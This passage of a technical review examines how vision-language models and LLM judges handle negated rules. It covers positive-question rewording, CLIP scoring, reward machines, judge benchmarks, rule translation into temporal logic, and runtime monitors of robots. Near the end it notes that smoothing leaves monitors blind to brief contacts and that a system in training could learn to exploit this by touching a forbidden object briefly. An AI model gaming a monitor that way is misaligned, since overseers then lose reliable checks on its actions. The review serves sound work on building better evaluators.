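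These results do not show that the robot learned what "except" means. Li and colleagues aimed to adapt the model to a given set of negated instructions, and they tested it on the same instructions they used in training, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. A table that matched each instruction to a suitable affirmative command might do just as well. Some of the simulated instructions come in opposite pairs, such as "except the chips" and "except the fries", so the model must at least tell those apart. But they did not test rewordings, such as "any bowl but the steel one", or exclusions that were not in the training set.

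### What an evaluator would need

Most of these fixes help a model find or do something permitted, whereas an evaluator has to recognise what is forbidden, and the two aims may sometimes conflict. NegaAlign makes the representation of an image under "not the knife" resemble the one under "hand me the spoon". This helps a robot choose what to pick up, but an evaluator has to watch the knife. Removing the unwanted concept from a caption's vector has a similar drawback. Know-Thy-Not suits an evaluator better because it looks for the unwanted object, but Kim and colleagues tested it on choosing captions and ranking pictures, and an evaluator also needs a score threshold that works across scenes.

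The closest evidence on a trained evaluator comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained a small judge on customer-service calls but did not report its results on negated guidelines separately. A direct test would compare an evaluator's verdicts on affirmative and negative wordings of the same rules before and after one of these fixes, and would include negations not used in training.

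## Can the check be arranged so that the model need not interpret a negation?

For many rules, the check can be arranged this way. To enforce "do not put the knife to the left of the plate", a developer can ask the evaluator whether the knife is to the left of the plate, then use a few lines of code to turn "yes" into "violation". The model only has to answer an affirmative question, which models usually do more accurately. But someone still has to translate the rule into that question correctly, and the model still has to identify what happened correctly.

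### Did the forbidden thing happen?

Let d₁ be the model's answer for the first moment of an episode, d₂ its answer for the second, and so on, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The code computes

violation = d₁ or d₂ or … or d_T

In Han and Kim's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed a counsellor's summary but still reported a violation of the rule against finishing without one. Asking it only whether the counsellor summarised the discussion would probably have prevented this error. It would presumably have answered "yes", and code would have marked the rule as kept. For their rule against giving advice without first asking a question, the model would have to identify which message first gives advice and which first asks a question. Code can then compare the message numbers.

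Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement for an LLM judge in *TriggerBench*, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give timely reminders. For example, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi and later says they have arrived. The chatbot should remind them about the cello. In the control version, the driver has already reminded the user, so the chatbot should not bring it up. The researchers asked the judge whether the response gave the reminder in both versions, so that it would not have to confirm an absence. The scoring program counts "yes" as a false alarm in the control version.

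A positive question can still confuse a judge if it presupposes something false. In some controls, a user with a $50 limit places a $30 order instead of an $80 one. It makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot reminded this user that they had exceeded the limit, so in these cases the judge saw only the reminder and the response, without the order.

The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with two of the researchers on 94.2% and 93.3% of 104 responses, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 97.1%, so the arrangement evidently works well. But only 24 of the responses came from controls, and the researchers did not compare the question with a negated version, so it is unclear how much the positive wording helped.

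### Leaving the reversal to code

A developer could also tell the model to do the conversion itself. Cai and colleagues tried this on NegVQA, which has two-choice questions such as "Who did not write this book?" They prompted models to remove the negation, answer the positive question, and then choose the other option. This raised accuracy for two InternVL3 models but lowered it for two Qwen3VL models, and Qwen3VL-2B fell from 51.0% to 29.8%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the model was probably answering the positive question and then failing to switch to the other option.

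Negating a question in NegVQA swaps its right and wrong options, so a program could ask the model the original question and choose the option the model didn't. Because code makes this switch every time, the program would be exactly as accurate on the negated questions as the model is on the originals. Qwen2-VL-72B would score 92.2% on the negated questions instead of 72.7%.

Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting, Cai and colleagues' method, leaves the negation in the question and helps the model interpret it. A grammar program reduces "Which animal is not standing?" to the skeleton "Which X is not Y?" The model receives three solved questions with the same skeleton and writes a one-sentence strategy for answering them. That strategy then goes before every question of the same type. Reusing strategies was about 43 times as fast as writing a new one for each question.

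The method improved all six models' scores on NegVQA. Qwen3VL-8B's score, for instance, rose from 70.6% to 75.5%. On the questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without", its score rose from 50.5% to 67.6%, and GPT-4o's rose from 56.6% to 64.2%.

Some of the gain on NegVQA may come from learning the format of the test. One strategy is to choose "the option that represents the incorrect or less accurate number", which works only when one of two options has to be wrong. When Cai and colleagues matched strategies to questions at random, the average score of three models still rose from 69.6% to 74.2%, compared with 77.0% for properly matched strategies. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on having the right strategy. The method could still be useful where users write their own rules and nobody has rewritten them as positive questions.

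### A score for "no toaster"

CLIP and other dual encoders can't follow instructions, but Pokhrel and colleagues apply the same idea to their similarity scores in *Negation Through Affirmation*. A small text model, with about 2 million parameters, separates what a caption affirms from what it denies. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP measures how well the picture matches "a kitchen", and the method lowers the score if the picture also strongly matches "a photo of a toaster". The caption "no toaster" affirms nothing, so its score comes from the evidence for a toaster alone:

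score = 2c − e

Here e is the strongest evidence for a toaster in any part of the picture, and c is a reference level that separates pictures with an object from pictures without it. The researchers estimated c from pictures that an object detector had labelled. If e is 0.05 above c, the score is 0.05 below c.

The table gives the share of NegBench's COCO questions that OpenAI's CLIP answered correctly.

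| Scoring method | Correct answer is affirmative | Correct answer is hybrid | Correct answer is only a negation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% | 39.3% |
| New method, each caption scored alone | 76.8% | 65.8% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| New method, using the competing captions | 76.6% | 75.5% | 84.5% | 78.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to an evaluator, which usually has one rule to check and no competing captions. The 84.5% in the third row is partly due to how the questions are built. The version in that row still got 50.0% of the negation-only questions right when the researchers removed all information from the picture.

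For a bare rule such as "no toaster", the method reverses the order in which CLIP would rank pictures for "toaster", so it can only be as good as CLIP's detection of toasters. But a developer can give the positive question to a better detector. On a test of choosing between a true and a false caption, one version of the method scored 75.2% with CLIP's evidence and 82.2% with a dedicated object detector's.

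The gains are much less certain when the negation concerns something other than an object's presence. Pokhrel and colleagues also tested 440 expressions that include negated attributes, actions and relations, such as "a fruit not in a bowl". Their best version scored 64.1% and plain CLIP scored 58.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. "Do not touch the knife" is one of these harder cases because it forbids an action.

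### Rules as small state machines

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so one question about the present is not enough. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, have a language model turn a written task into a reward machine, a small set of states that records how far an agent has got. In one task, the agent must pick up a red, a blue and a green ball in that order and never pick up a box. The machine looks roughly like this:

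start → (red ball) → state 1 → (blue ball) → state 2 → (green ball) → success

any state → (box) → failure

A vision-language model identifies the events without being given the rule. For each object, it only has to find the frame, if any, in which the object disappears because the agent picked it up. Code tracks the order of these events and enforces the "never" in the rule.

The researchers used these machines to reward agents during training. The table compares these agents' success rates with those of agents rewarded by a vision-language model that received the whole task and judged when it was complete. The last column shows success rates with the true event labels in place of the model's.

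| Task | Model judges the whole task | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured objects in order, avoiding triangles | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Pick up balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| Visit coloured triangles in order (no prohibition) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Close and lock a drawer and a window | 9% | 53% | 97% |

Much of the improvement must come from keeping track of progress rather than from avoiding negation, because it is just as large on the task without a prohibition. The 56% is also weak evidence about the labels, since true labels raised it by only 2 points.

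Experts wrote the machines for these training runs. In a separate test, Gemma 4 31B wrote a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, including all 20 attempts at the two tasks with prohibitions. The other six attempts produced malformed machines, which a program can detect before anyone uses them.

In the drawer and window task, the model labels whether the window is fully open, and the code reintroduces a negation by treating "not open" as closed. The model recognised only 40.3% of the frames in which the window was open, so the code would have treated many open windows as closed. Overall, the model's window labels were right on 59.0% of frames, while always answering "no" would have been right on 63.9%. A different training algorithm still reached 92% success with the same labels, so the damage depends on how the agent learns.

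Parac and colleagues also flipped labels at random in the task with the triangles. Flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of them put the machine in the wrong state at some point in 11%, 37% and 64% of episodes, respectively. At 5%, the agents' success rate fell from 95% to 42%, but only to 79% when the program kept a probability for each state instead of committing to one. That version uses the labels' known error rates and simple facts about the scene. For example, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a label of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In their worked example, "red" alone leaves a 94% probability that the agent has not reached a red object, while "red" and "circle" together give an 84% probability that it has.

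The positive questions also contain some negation. The prompt about disappearing objects includes a warning that an object merely out of view does not count, and the prompt about the window includes a similar warning about a partly open window.

### Showing the judge only the relevant text

A judge of a long document also has to find the passage that a rule applies to. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much finding the passage in advance helps. Its benchmark asks models to write documents in which each constraint applies to one section. People labelled 305 pairs of constraints and responses, 227 as meeting the constraint and 78 as violating it. Judges then received either the full instructions and the whole document, or a short description of the section and only the text that the constraint governs.

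| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught, out of 78 | Compliant cases rejected, out of 227 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Governed text only | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Governed text only | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |

Replacing the whole document with a shorter prompt raised macro-F1 by 11 points for one judge and 19 for the other, more than any other change the researchers tried. With the whole document, Qwen2.5-32B was more likely to reject a compliant case than a violation. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges of long documents mostly fail to find the right passage. However, the shorter prompt also left out all the other constraints, which may account for some of the gain.

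Even the best judge still passed 45 of the 78 violations, and the constraints in this test mostly require content rather than forbid it. Cutting down the text also works better for "do not mention prices in the introduction", which applies to one section, than for "do not reveal a customer's address", which applies to the whole record. A judge that checked each message separately would miss an address that the agent revealed in parts over several messages.

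### Translating the rule

The positive question mainly changes the first of the four steps in a check. Someone translates the rule once, so the model doesn't have to read it every time. A person can review that translation, but any mistake in it will affect every episode.

Language models have a mixed record at translating requirements into formal logic. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, and got 49 right. In one case it read "unless" as a simple negation, when the requirement meant that a calculation should continue until some condition occurred.

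Newer models do better but still make serious mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they handled much of the benchmark well but often reversed the "if" and "then" of one requirement. Suppose the rule is that if an agent deletes a file, the user must have confirmed it. The reversed rule would require the agent to delete the file if the user has confirmed. A check based on it would pass every unconfirmed deletion and flag an agent that got permission but left the file alone. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often translated only one of these two parts.

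Someone has to decide what an ambiguous rule means before translating it into a formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT for all the readings of five ambiguous sentences, and 11 of the 14 formulas it returned were correct. ChatGPT's main mistake was applying a prohibition to the wrong period of time. For example, in "go to the shelf, then go to the door and avoid the wet floor", "avoid the wet floor" could apply to the whole trip or only to the walk to the door.

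*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) lets a translator decline when a translation looks unreliable, and limits how often the system accepts a wrong one. A developer with few rules can also test each translation on short invented records, including a clear violation, a permitted exception and a case that falls just short of a violation.

### One question, 300 frames

Even with a correct translation, the model's errors on single frames add up. Suppose the robot never touches the knife in a 30-second episode with ten frames a second. By the earlier calculation, a model that wrongly answers "yes" in 1% of frames, with independent errors, will raise an alarm in about 95% of such episodes and make three false detections per episode on average. For the model to flag only 5% of these episodes, its false-alarm rate per frame would have to fall to about 0.017%, or one in roughly 5,800 frames.

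The usual remedy is smoothing, for example by requiring several detections in a row. The next table assumes that the model detects a real violation in 90% of the frames that show it, again independently in each frame. It ignores false detections in nearby frames, which could count toward the required number.

| Detections in a row required | Clean episodes flagged | Touch of 1 frame caught | Touch of 3 frames caught | Violation of 6 seconds caught |
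|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0% | 73% | Nearly 100% |

Smoothing has almost no downside if the robot leaves the knife in the wrong place for six seconds. But with a rule against touching the knife, it misses every contact shorter than the required run. A system in training could learn to exploit this by touching the knife very briefly.

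Smoothing is less effective than the table suggests because real errors are not independent. If a reflection makes the gripper appear to touch the knife for a full second, the model may produce ten false detections in a row, enough to set off an alarm under any of these settings. The developer would then get more false alarms than the table shows and still miss the brief touches.

A checker can reduce false alarms without requiring a violation to last. It can compare different kinds of evidence from the same moment, as RM-VLM does with colour and shape labels. A robot's force sensor, for example, could confirm a contact that appears in only one frame. The checker can also ask about the whole episode. Parac and colleagues asked the model which objects had disappeared, which gives it one chance per object to raise a false alarm instead of one per frame. Going by the published precision, this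 method falsely reported a box pickup in roughly one of every 70 episodes, although a program also used the agent's record of its actions to identify the exact moment.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compared two similar designs on scenes of a pedestrian crossing. The first predicts only the current state, and code reconstructs the history. The second directly predicts how well each condition held over a period of time. The first was easier to train and gave tighter guarantees over short periods, but the second gave guarantees up to four times tighter over long periods.

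A developer can also keep the sensitive setting and send every detection to a slower check. With three false detections per clean episode, the slower check would examine about three frames instead of 300. It could not detect a touch that the camera missed, so the code should still return "cannot tell" when something blocks the view.
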